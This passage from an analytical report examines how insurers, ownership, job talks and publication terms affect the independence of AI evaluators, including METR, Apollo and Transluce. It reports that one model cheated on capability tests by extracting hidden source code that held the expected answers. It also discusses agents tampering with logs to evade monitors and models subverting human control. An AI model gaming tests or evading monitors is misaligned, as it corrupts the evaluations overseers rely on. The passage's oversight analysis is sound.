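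Unlike most cyber insurance clients, AI developers are few and very large. An insurer might spend £1 million testing one before covering it, though spending that much on a small business would be absurd. The insurer would still need people who can run the tests, and they may well come from the same evaluators that developers use now.

#### Would they care about the largest losses?

An insurer's financial interest in preventing a disaster is limited to what it would have to pay. Suppose a policy covers up to £500 million, and a £1 million investigation would reveal and fix a flaw. If the flaw adds two percentage points to the annual chance of a full claim, it costs the insurer an average of £10 million a year, and the investigation is easily worth it. If the flaw instead adds a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a £100 billion catastrophe, the average harm is still £10 million a year, but the insurer's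 share is only £50,000, so it would save money by not investigating.

Weil accepts that, for extreme risks, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He proposes requiring insurers to disclose their risk assessments, holding them liable for false ones, and keeping some public oversight. He also expects that measures against ordinary losses, such as better containment of models under test, will prevent some catastrophes. That seems plausible for a model that escapes through weak security, but less so for a danger that doesn't cause a small loss first.

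AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests covering more of these losses with catastrophe bonds. Investors would put up money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer, but would lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happened. Because the money would already be set aside, payouts wouldn't depend on an insurer's ability to pay. Investors would want to know the risk before buying, so they might also pay for audits. But the bonds would cover only as much as investors were willing to lose.

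#### Would they want the developer's business?

An insurer can lose a client by asking too many questions. Schwarcz and Wolff expect clients and brokers to press for light assessments, as they have in cyber insurance. If the law required insurance, developers couldn't go without it, but they could still move to a less demanding insurer. That insurer would eventually lose money on the risks it misjudged, but perhaps only years after its staff had collected their bonuses for winning the client.

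The effect also depends on how much of the market an insurer covers. A reply to Schwarcz and Wolff published by the Institute for Law & AI argues that an insurer covering most of an industry has a stronger reason to invest in safety measures that benefit everyone, because they reduce claims from many of its clients.

Developers might also own the insurer. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that if AI companies had to share the cost of any catastrophe one of them caused, they might form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Many large American law firms already insure themselves this way. Each developer would then have a reason to want strict audits of the others. But with only four or five members, they could agree to be lenient with one another, particularly over disasters too large for the mutual to pay for. A regulator would need to treat an auditor hired by such a mutual as connected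 to the mutual's members.

Ordinary insurers have less reason than developers to hire an auditor who is independent only in name, since a false report could cost them money. But they benefit from knowing the risk, not from telling the public about it. Schwarcz and Wolff write that the lawyers cyber insurers provide sometimes don't want investigators to record which safeguards were in place, in case victims use the records in court. An insurer could likewise commission an excellent AI audit and keep it secret, so Weil's disclosure rule matters for ordinary risks as well as extreme ones.

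### What carries over to AI

The most transferable result from Gujarat is that the same firms reported differently depending on who hired them and whether someone checked their work. This suggests that changing how auditors are hired and checked can improve those already in the market. The S&P study also suggests that who pays matters, although better information might explain some of the rise in ratings.

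Assigning auditors by lottery is harder when there are few of them. In its first year, the Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms, all certified for the same kind of work. The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve members with different specialities, so a random draw could send biosecurity experts to examine how a model was trained. If only two organisations can do a particular audit, choosing between them at random adds little independence, and paying to train more auditors would probably help more.

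An embedded AI evaluator may also need weeks to understand a developer's systems, whereas a pollution inspector can do useful work in a day. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors have to learn a client's business. *Addressing the Auditor Independence Puzzle* (Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez, 2019) describes the same trade-off in financial auditing, where familiarity with a client can improve an audit but make the auditor less independent. A fixed three-year term would give AI auditors time to learn, provided neither side could end it early without the regulator's consent.

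Back-checks need something definite to measure. The colleges in Gujarat could return to the same chimney and use the same method, and the legal limit was a number. Bond ratings are more of a judgement, but researchers can eventually see which companies default. A second team could rerun Larchmere's 100 attempts to tamper with logs, provided the developer had kept the same version of the monitor. It might still get 85 where the first team got 93, because the teams disagreed about how to count late alarms. If the regulator paid auditors for matching the second team, the auditors would have an incentive to guess that team's opinion.

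Repeating parts of an AI audit would still be useful where the rules are clear in advance. It would expose a front that had invented its results, as many auditors in Gujarat did, but not one that ran easy tests chosen by the developer and reported the results accurately. The team repeating the audit would have to design some tests of its own to catch that.

More accurate reports reduced pollution in Gujarat partly because the regulator was willing to act on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the sample factories that submitted audits. A developer has much less reason to fix a problem that an honest auditor finds if no regulator, customer or insurer will act on it.

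## Influence through owners and staff

Even if a regulator assigned AI auditors by lottery and a public fund paid them, a developer could own part of an auditor or offer jobs to its staff, ties that would not show up in the auditor's fees.

### What an owner can do

A shareholder with more than half the votes in a company can normally replace its directors. A developer that owned 60% of Larchmere might never need to give an order about an audit, because Larchmere's director would know that the developer could dismiss her. If the developer's parent company owned Larchmere, the developer and Larchmere would be sister companies, and bad news about the developer would hurt the parent of both, as happened with SPEA and the Morandi bridge.

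Smaller stakes are harder to judge because investors in young companies often negotiate rights beyond their votes, such as a seat on the board, a veto over the budget or a sale, or regular access to internal information. A developer with 8% of Larchmere and a veto over its budget could have more influence on its testing than a passive investor with 30%. Shareholders can put these rights in a private agreement that isn't filed with the company register, so an assessor would have to ask for it.

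A developer can also influence an evaluator that it might buy. Suppose a developer is considering paying £200 million for Larchmere, whose lead auditor owns 1% of the shares. If a harsh report would cut the chance of a sale from 30% to 10%, it would cost her an expected £400,000, assuming her shares are worth little otherwise. She can work this out without the developer mentioning the report.

### Goodfire, Anthropic and OpenAI

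Goodfire, which sells tools for studying the internal workings of AI models, has links to two rival developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. In April 2025, it raised $50 million in a round led by Menlo Ventures, which had also invested heavily in Anthropic. Anthropic took part too, and according to Longterm Wiki, this was its first direct investment in another company. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors.

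The companies announced all of this themselves, but only the press has reported what happened in between. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes several conversations between Goodfire and OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand that summer's security breaches. A companion article, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, reports that the talks were about "a possible acquisition or partnership" and that Altman was especially interested in the work of a Goodfire researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise.

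If Goodfire did refuse an offer of more than $5 billion from OpenAI, OpenAI probably doesn't control it. But that decision was about Goodfire's own future rather than a finding about one of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could make another offer.

Anthropic's investment creates a different problem, because Anthropic competes with OpenAI, the company Goodfire is assessing. A harsh report might help Anthropic's business, but a lenient one might revive OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire, and Anthropic would profit from that sale if it still had its shares. There is no reason to expect these opposing incentives to cancel out.

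In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) observes that the public announcements don't reveal whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Finding out would require knowing how large Anthropic's stake is, whether Anthropic still holds it, and what rights came with it. OpenAI also has a reason to want these details, since an investor with access to Goodfire's information might learn something about OpenAI's models.

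Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the companies they evaluate, but that rule doesn't cover a developer holding shares in an evaluator. Bak-Coleman points to a stricter model in medicine. When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write treatment guidelines, they count ties to the maker of a competing product as relevant. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

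Goodfire's shareholders would matter much more if it gave the public a verdict on OpenAI's models, instead of mainly helping OpenAI's own researchers.

### An evaluator in job talks

On 5 November 2026, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It disclosed that one of the evaluators had been in talks with Anthropic about a job. According to Bak-Coleman, METR answered "No" to a checklist question about whether any evaluator was also working for the company. The answer was accurate because the checklist, which comes from the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations (AEF-1), covers current employment but not possible future jobs.

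METR's general policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest. In this case it disclosed the talks, but Bak-Coleman does not report whether it also took the evaluator off any part of the work or had a colleague check their decisions, which would make a large difference.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. If the evaluator in question worked full time throughout, they did about 40% of the work.

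The work also involved a lot of judgement. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses of one of its main measures gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted could be read in several ways.

It's unclear which estimate Anthropic would have preferred, because news that its models are improving quickly might please investors but alarm regulators. A reader who learns of the job talks has reason to trust the estimate less, but doesn't know whether to adjust it up or down. METR could help by stating who made the main analytical choices and whether colleagues with no such ties would have made the same ones.

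There is good evidence from the credit rating industry that talks about a job can affect judgement. Credit rating analysts sometimes go to work for companies they have rated. In 2016, Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before moving, the analysts had inflated the ratings of their future employers, but not those of the other companies they covered.

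Hoping for a job somewhere in an industry can make people stricter. In a 2015 paper, Ed deHaan and colleagues studied 336 lawyers who worked on accounting cases for the SEC and found that those with better prospects in private practice had generally been more aggressive. This was probably because winning hard cases showed their skill. The exception was some lawyers in Washington who later joined firms that defended the SEC's targets. An AI evaluator who wants to impress the whole field likewise has a reason to find serious flaws, but one who is negotiating a salary with the developer may want to avoid annoying it.

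### Former employees, relatives and friends

Past ties can matter too. Bak-Coleman describes a researcher who advised OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people, and whom OpenAI credits as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card. The researcher later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Another researcher left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI among other companies. METR did not list this recent employment in the report's AEF-1 checklist. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

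Neither case shows that anyone was biased. Former employees may be loyal to their old colleagues, but some leave because they distrust the company, and they often know where to look for problems. Any shares they still hold in the developer are easier to assess, because they will lose money if its value falls.

Relatives' shares create almost the same incentive. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who gives his shares in a developer to his sister before assessing the company. He argues that AEF-1's checklist would miss this because its questions about family holdings cover partners and dependants but not siblings.

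Friendship is harder to regulate. METR has disclosed that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some AI companies' staff. Gyges argues that accountants' rules, which treat living with or dating someone at the client as a conflict, would probably require METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. He suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. The suggestion is reasonable even if one rejects his conclusion, because METR would otherwise decide for itself whether its staff's friendships are conflicts.

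METR disclosed a milder form of this pressure in its *Frontier Risk Report*. It wrote that its need for good working relationships with companies had affected some smaller decisions, such as how hard it resisted redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither well supported nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and those omissions may have been correct. But a friendly relationship can affect whether an auditor considers a claim relevant enough to argue over, without anyone noticing.

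### How honest people become biased

In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), the psychologists Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman gave participants the same information about a company that was for sale. Some participants acted for the buyer and others for the seller, and both sides valued the company. The researchers then asked for private estimates and rewarded accuracy. These estimates still favoured each participant's own side, so the participants apparently believed their biased figures and were not just saying what their clients wanted to hear.

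Bazerman, Moore and the economist George Loewenstein described this line of research in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2002. In one experiment, the private estimates of the sellers' auditors averaged 30% higher than those of the buyers' auditors. In another, 139 auditors from a large American accounting firm judged five ambiguous sets of accounts. Half imagined that they had been hired by the company that wrote the accounts, and half that they had been hired by someone doing business with it. The first group was on average 30% more likely to accept the accounts.

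These auditors had no real client or fee. A real client might have biased them more, but review by colleagues or the risk of a lawsuit might have made them more careful.

Later studies have mostly had similar results. In 2013 Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders, telling some that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. Those who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. The experts were paid and believed the work was real, which answers part of the objection to the earlier studies. But the difference was much smaller on some measures, and some experts showed no sign of bias.

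Reminding auditors of their professional identity may reduce the effect. In a 2015 study by the accounting researcher Tim Bauer, auditors who identified more strongly with a client were more willing to accept its preferred accounting, but such reminders weakened this tendency.

An assessor could look for a front by searching the auditor's records for instructions from the developer, but that search would not reveal unconscious bias. To look for bias, the assessor could check whether close decisions nearly always went the developer's way. It is better to make those decisions before anyone knows whom they will help. If, before running the test, Larchmere's staff had written down how late an alarm could be, they could not have been swayed by knowing that eight late alarms would decide the result.

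Disclosing a conflict does less to prevent bias. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who earned more if the estimates were high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. One explanation is that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning. In later experiments by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, however, advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. Disclosure is therefore more useful if evaluators have to disclose a conflict while they can still turn down the assignment or postpone the job talks.

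### Working inside the company

Embedded evaluators spend weeks or months with the people whose work they judge. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used a similar arrangement since the late 1970s. Its resident inspectors are stationed at nuclear power plants, where they can walk around the site and question staff every working day. The NRC pays them, decides their promotions, bans them from owning shares in the companies it regulates, and normally moves them to another site within seven years.

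Resident inspectors can still miss problems, and at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio the reason seems to have been misplaced trust more than obedience to the owner. In March 2002, workers there found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Inspectors had seen warning signs, including acid deposits, but had not understood how serious they were. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that the NRC had asked fewer questions because it thought Davis-Besse was well run.

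The clearest evidence of leniency at Davis-Besse concerned NRC officials who didn't work at the plant. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had let the plant postpone a shutdown for inspection, largely to limit the cost to the plant's owner. The NRC's chairman rejected that finding. If the finding is right, keeping inspectors out of the plant would not have prevented the leniency.

Boeing is a more worrying example. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of Boeing's own employees check on its behalf that aircraft designs meet safety rules. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the employees in this role who responded said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

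Boeing was then developing the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. A 2020 report by a US House committee described an early simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and judged the outcome catastrophic. Some of the employees acting for the FAA knew about this result but didn't tell the agency. The rules may not have required them to, and the committee didn't establish that they kept quiet because of pressure.

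Congress responded in 2020 by giving the FAA more say over who does this work and prohibiting Boeing from interfering with it. Boeing also changed whom these employees report to. In February 2024, an expert panel convened by the FAA concluded that the new reporting lines had reduced but not removed the opportunities for retaliation, because managers could still affect the employees' pay and furlough ranking.

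The resident inspectors and the Boeing employees both worked beside the people they checked, but only the Boeing employees depended on the company for their careers. Two examples can't prove that this explains the difference, and flaws in an aircraft design may be harder to see than acid on a reactor. But the examples suggest that an assessor should worry less about where evaluators work than about who can promote or dismiss them.

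On that measure, most embedded AI evaluators are closer to resident inspectors, because their own organisations employ them. But the NRC doesn't need a plant owner's permission to send an inspector, whereas OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and may screen them for conflicts of interest as well as security. OpenAI has good reason to look for ties to its rivals but much less reason to object to an evaluator who likes OpenAI, so someone else should check for that bias.

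### Safeguards and ways around them

#### Waiting periods

A waiting period stops people from moving directly between an auditor and its client. American law, for example, bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm during the previous year. OpenAI lists "cool off periods" among its protocols for embedded assessors.

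A developer could offer an evaluator a job that starts the day after the waiting period ends, or find them a job at a friendly company in the meantime. The ban would therefore have to cover not only employment but also negotiations and informal promises, which are hard to detect. Even so, a long wait makes a promised job less valuable, particularly in an industry where the developer's plans may change within months.

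#### Bans on holding shares

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. Apollo also refuses investments, and grants unconnected to an evaluation contract, from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. This became more important in January 2026, when Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, which can have shareholders. METR is a nonprofit, so it has no shareholders, and it does not accept donations from employees of leading AI developers.

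An evaluator can get around a ban on owning shares in the developer by giving them to a relative, perhaps with a private understanding that the relative will return them. The ban may also fail to cover shares in a cloud company that owns part of the developer. A strict rule would cover close relatives and large indirect holdings, but not ordinary pension funds, which hold small stakes in many companies.

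#### Rotation

American rules require the partner in charge of a listed company's audit to hand over after five years. Some evidence from factory inspections suggests that familiarity affects what auditors report. In a 2016 paper, Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply large brands, and found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before. Some factories may have improved after the earlier visit, so familiarity may not explain the whole difference.

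Rotating the lead auditor does little good if the outgoing auditor chooses a close colleague as successor, or if all the available evaluators belong to the same circle of friends. If the developer controls the whole firm, the new lead auditor will take the same orders as the last one.

#### Voting control by auditors

EU law requires qualified auditors to hold most of the votes in an audit firm, which limits outside investors' power. Oxera's *Ownership rules of audit firms and their consequences for audit market concentration* (2007), a study for the European Commission, examined what would happen without this rule. Oxera concluded that outside control was unlikely to harm auditors' independence much in practice. It acknowledged that a firm would face a new conflict of interest if it audited another company with the same parent, but thought specific rules could deal with that. Its evidence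 was limited because almost nobody it consulted had experienced a market without such restrictions.

Auditors can hold voting control of their firm and still depend on another company, as happened in the United States, which has similar rules. In 1999 H&R Block, a tax-preparation company, bought most of the accounting firm McGladrey & Pullen, but not its audit practice. The partners kept the audit firm, as the rules required, but it relied on H&R Block's new subsidiary for staff and office services. The arrangement was legal and disclosed, and the partners ended it by buying the business back in 2011. A developer could similarly give Larchmere's auditors every vote while supplying all their staff.

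### What strict bans would cost

Evaluators can reply that people who understand the most advanced models mostly learned about them at AI companies. Goodfire, for example, says its team includes people who helped start interpretability work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An evaluator with no industry ties might be independent but fail to notice that a developer had given it a misleading test.

How many qualified auditors are lost by excluding former developer staff depends on how wide the ban is. Suppose 80 people in the world can do a particular audit. Twenty have never worked for a leading developer, and each of four developers has employed a different 15 of the rest within the past four years. If nobody may audit a company they worked for in that time, 65 people are still available for each audit. If nobody who worked for any of the four may audit any of them, only 20 are left. The wider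 ban would make some sense for people who still hold shares in a rival, but for the others it would exclude many skilled auditors to prevent a fairly weak conflict of interest.

A waiting period after an audit has a different drawback, because it makes evaluation a worse job. Suppose an evaluator earns £150,000 and a developer would pay her £450,000. A two-year ban on joining any developer could cost her £600,000, and that prospect might deter her from ever becoming an evaluator. If the ban covered only the developer she had audited, she could still join a competitor. Apollo argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, which would narrow the pay gap, but the money might come from developers.

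Ownership rules can also make it harder to start or expand an evaluator. Oxera estimated that audit firms owned by their staff may need to earn returns about 10 percentage points higher than a diversified investor would require, though it lacked the data to measure this precisely. Nonprofits avoid the problem by raising donations, but for-profit evaluators need investors. Banning investment only from AI developers would restrict funding much less than banning all outside control, because there are many other investors.

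People with ties can also contribute without deciding the result. A former OpenAI engineer could explain to an audit team how OpenAI's monitoring works and suggest ways to defeat it, while someone else judged whether the monitor had passed. The cardiologists' rule is similar, since it lets a member speak but not vote. Separating the roles would be harder in a team of two or three, where the person who best understands the evidence may be the only one able to judge it.

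## Who controls what the evaluator sees and publishes

Suppose Larchmere takes no money from the developer and none of its staff want a job there. The developer still owns the monitor Larchmere is testing, keeps the logs and employs the engineers who can explain them. The developer can therefore shape the report through its decisions as host, without paying anyone.

### One evaluation from start to finish

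The developer first decides whether to let Larchmere in, and then has a say in which question Larchmere investigates. Larchmere might test whether the monitor catches agents that tamper with their logs, or whether an agent could do serious damage before anyone responded to an alarm. The developer would probably prefer the log-tampering test because it has prepared for it. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's plans for METR, which divide this choice between the two organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model earns rewards for good results) and will set its own priorities within that run. Other runs fall outside this phase.

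The developer also supplies the version to test. It could give Larchmere a newer monitor than the one watching its agents, or set the monitor to raise more alarms than the developer's staff could handle on a normal day. Larchmere would have to check that the monitor it tested matched the one in use. This is harder when an evaluator reaches a model only through the developer's servers, because the evaluator largely has to trust the developer about which model is answering. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June 2026.

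Larchmere asks for six months of logs and receives a sample. If the developer chose the sample, it may have left out a bad week, deliberately or because that week's files were in an awkward format. Interviews raise the same problem. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff for its November assessment, according to Bot Mutiny. An evaluator can learn a lot from fifteen people if it picks them and their managers aren't present.

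A short deadline makes it easier for a false claim to pass, even if nobody lies. The developer says its monitor catches at least nine in ten attempts, but suppose it catches eight in ten. If Larchmere has time for 100 attempts, the monitor has only about a 0.6% chance of catching 90 or more and appearing to meet the claim. If Larchmere has time for only 20, the chance of catching 18 or more is about 21%.

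The developer then reads a draft to check the facts. This is reasonable, since Larchmere may have misread a log or described an attack in too much detail. But the developer has little reason to point out mistakes in its own favour. If the draft contains ten errors, five in each direction, and the developer corrects only those that hurt it, the final report has five errors, all in the developer's favour. Larchmere's staff could reduce this bias by having a colleague look for errors that favour the developer.

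After that, the developer may ask Larchmere to remove confidential details, and the developer's lawyers may take days or months to decide which ones. If they take months, a report meant to inform a model's launch could appear when millions of people are already using the model. The developer also decides whether to invite Larchmere back, and Larchmere's staff know this from the start.

### What the agreements allow

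When Anthropic announced its contract with Accenture in September 2026, it acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Evaluators have negotiated their own terms, which differ a good deal.

METR wrote its GPT-5.6 Sol report under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would check only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions because of their review. But METR told readers that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and therefore asked them not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

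Anthropic's terms for METR's embedded team, announced that October, are more generous. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes Anthropic as saying that it cannot veto publication. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, but may not reveal what Anthropic removed.

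Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI allows OpenAI to request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but, in words quoted by Mowshowitz, "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Under an unusual rule, Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo establishes it some other way. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks, Apollo could confirm this from the logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

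This rule is defensible because a single engineer may be wrong or may know only part of the story. But it gives OpenAI a great deal of control over facts that the logs don't record, such as a manager telling staff not to investigate something. Apollo's right to report a refusal helps only if readers can tell what kind of fact OpenAI refused to confirm. The statement "OpenAI declined one attestation" could refer to an unimportant date or to the most serious thing anyone told Apollo in four months.

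| Evaluation | What the developer could block | What it could redact | What the evaluator could disclose about the limits | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Conclusions that depended on non-public information | Confidential information | OpenAI's right of approval | METR |
| METR embedded at Anthropic, terms announced October 2026 | Nothing | Information in narrow, preset categories | Whether METR considers the redactions justified | Сизов |
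| Apollo embedded at OpenAI, November 2026 | Findings that rest only on staff conversations | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Effects of redactions and refused attestations | Mowshowitz |
| Transluce embedded at OpenAI, November 2026 | Results about internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Refused access, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions | Transluce |

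A right of approval matters even if both sides expect the developer never to use it. In the late 1980s a drug company paid Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare its thyroid drug, Synthroid, with cheaper versions. Her contract barred her from publishing without the company's written consent. When she found that the cheaper drugs were equivalent, the company attacked the study and invoked the contract. Dong withdrew her paper from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in January 1995, days before it was due to appear, and the journal did not publish it until April 1997.

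The published summaries of AI agreements also leave some doubt about how the terms work in practice. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared three weeks after Anthropic announced its narrow categories, discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information in it. METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic probably had this broader right because METR began the work in August, under an earlier agreement. Outsiders cannot see how narrow the categories are until METR publishes an assessment under the new terms.

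Transluce faces a different restriction. It can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about any such model. If it found deception in the internal model and none in the released ones, its public report could describe only the released ones. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a board committee that oversees safety, would receive the full version, but the public would have no way of knowing that this version also reported deception.

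### When a true finding sounds like approval

METR's GPT-5.6 Sol report concluded that the model did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR had mostly tested what the model could do, not whether it would misuse its abilities, and even the ability tests had gone badly. Someone who read only the conclusion might mistake it for a finding that the model was safe.

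METR normally estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same way, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours if the cheating attempts were discarded, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours for that last estimate. METR considered none of these figures robust. It based its conclusion partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI progress.

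METR explained all this, so its report does not mislead anyone who reads it through, but someone else's summary of it could. "METR found that the model was below the Critical threshold" would be accurate but would leave out the failed measurement, the source of the benchmark scores and the alignment testing that METR did not do.

A published figure can be accurate and still tell readers less than the private version. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and although the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, it said that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor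 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's wording was consistent with its central estimate, but most readers would not have guessed how close that estimate was to two.

An evaluation's scope can also shrink while its title stays the same. Apollo planned to examine whether OpenAI's models try to subvert human control during training, testing and internal use, and whether anyone would notice. In December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo may be unable to reach a definite answer and had already said the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

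A clean result from a narrow examination can be weak evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that one of a model's ten training stages rewarded deception. An evaluator picks a stage at random, examines it perfectly and finds nothing. The reader's estimate should fall only to about 28%. If the developer picked a stage that it knew was clean, the estimate should not fall at all. In both cases the evaluator could truthfully write that it had found no evidence of rewarded deception, so it should say in the same sentence that it examined one of ten stages and who chose that stage.

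### Judging a conclusion without the evidence

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's November assessment of how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood, calls this kind of arrangement, in which an assessor reads private evidence and gives the public a conclusion that depends on it, "evidence-laundering". He means nothing sinister by the term and plans to find a milder one. His definition covers an assessor that reports only that "based on private facts, things look ok", but not one that reports a plain fact, even if readers must trust that the fact is true.

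Cotra's case for publishing evidence rests on a similar distinction, between trusting evaluators not to lie and trusting their judgement. If Larchmere reports that eight alarms came ten minutes late, readers must trust that this is true but can decide for themselves whether the delay is acceptable. If it reports only that "the monitor performed adequately", they must trust its judgement as well.

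Readers can sometimes work out how much the missing evidence could matter. Suppose Larchmere's public report shows that the monitor caught 74 of 80 attempts, and the developer has withheld the other 20 because they would teach attackers too much. The monitor's total must lie between 74 and 94, and the claimed total of 90 holds only if the monitor caught at least 16 of the hidden 20. The developer could settle this by releasing the number of hidden attempts the monitor caught, without describing any of them. Refusing to release even that number would be hard to explain on security grounds.

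Evaluators can also tell readers whether they accept the redactions. METR (2025) compared the public and private versions of an Anthropic report on sabotage by its models and found that the redactions were accurately marked and, on balance, justified. For a similar later report, METR (2026) saw the unredacted original and judged the redactions against four criteria. These reviews are useful, but readers who doubt METR have to trust its judgment of the redactions too. A second body that could see the same evidence would help more. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said of METR's arrangement with Anthropic that repeatable tests matter alongside access.

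A committee of the British House of Commons has asked to be such a body. In November 2026 its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's assessment of AI research at the company. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused for the company, saying that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. The same day, Byrne (2026), in a letter with the same title, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted the commercial reasons for not publishing the missing information, but argued that they did not stop Anthropic from showing it to the committee in private.

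Byrne's argument seems right in principle. The fear that rivals will read a document justifies keeping it from rivals, but a committee can read it without publishing it. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks and that politicians may lack the expertise to interpret the data. It could address both concerns by letting the committee send one or two technical advisers to read the report at Anthropic's office.

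Evaluators face a similar problem when a developer withholds information from them. Buck describes two options. The evaluator can give its best guess, which rewards developers for hiding unusually bad results, or it can assume the worst, which discourages hiding but means its ratings no longer reflect what it believes. He gives the example of AI Lab Watch, a website that scored Google poorly on security because the company disclosed little about its security practices. Some Google DeepMind staff then considered the site less credible.

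An evaluator can avoid much of the difficulty by reporting both its best guess about the risk and how far the evidence it saw would support that guess on its own. METR did this in October 2026.

### METR's October review

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public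 also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

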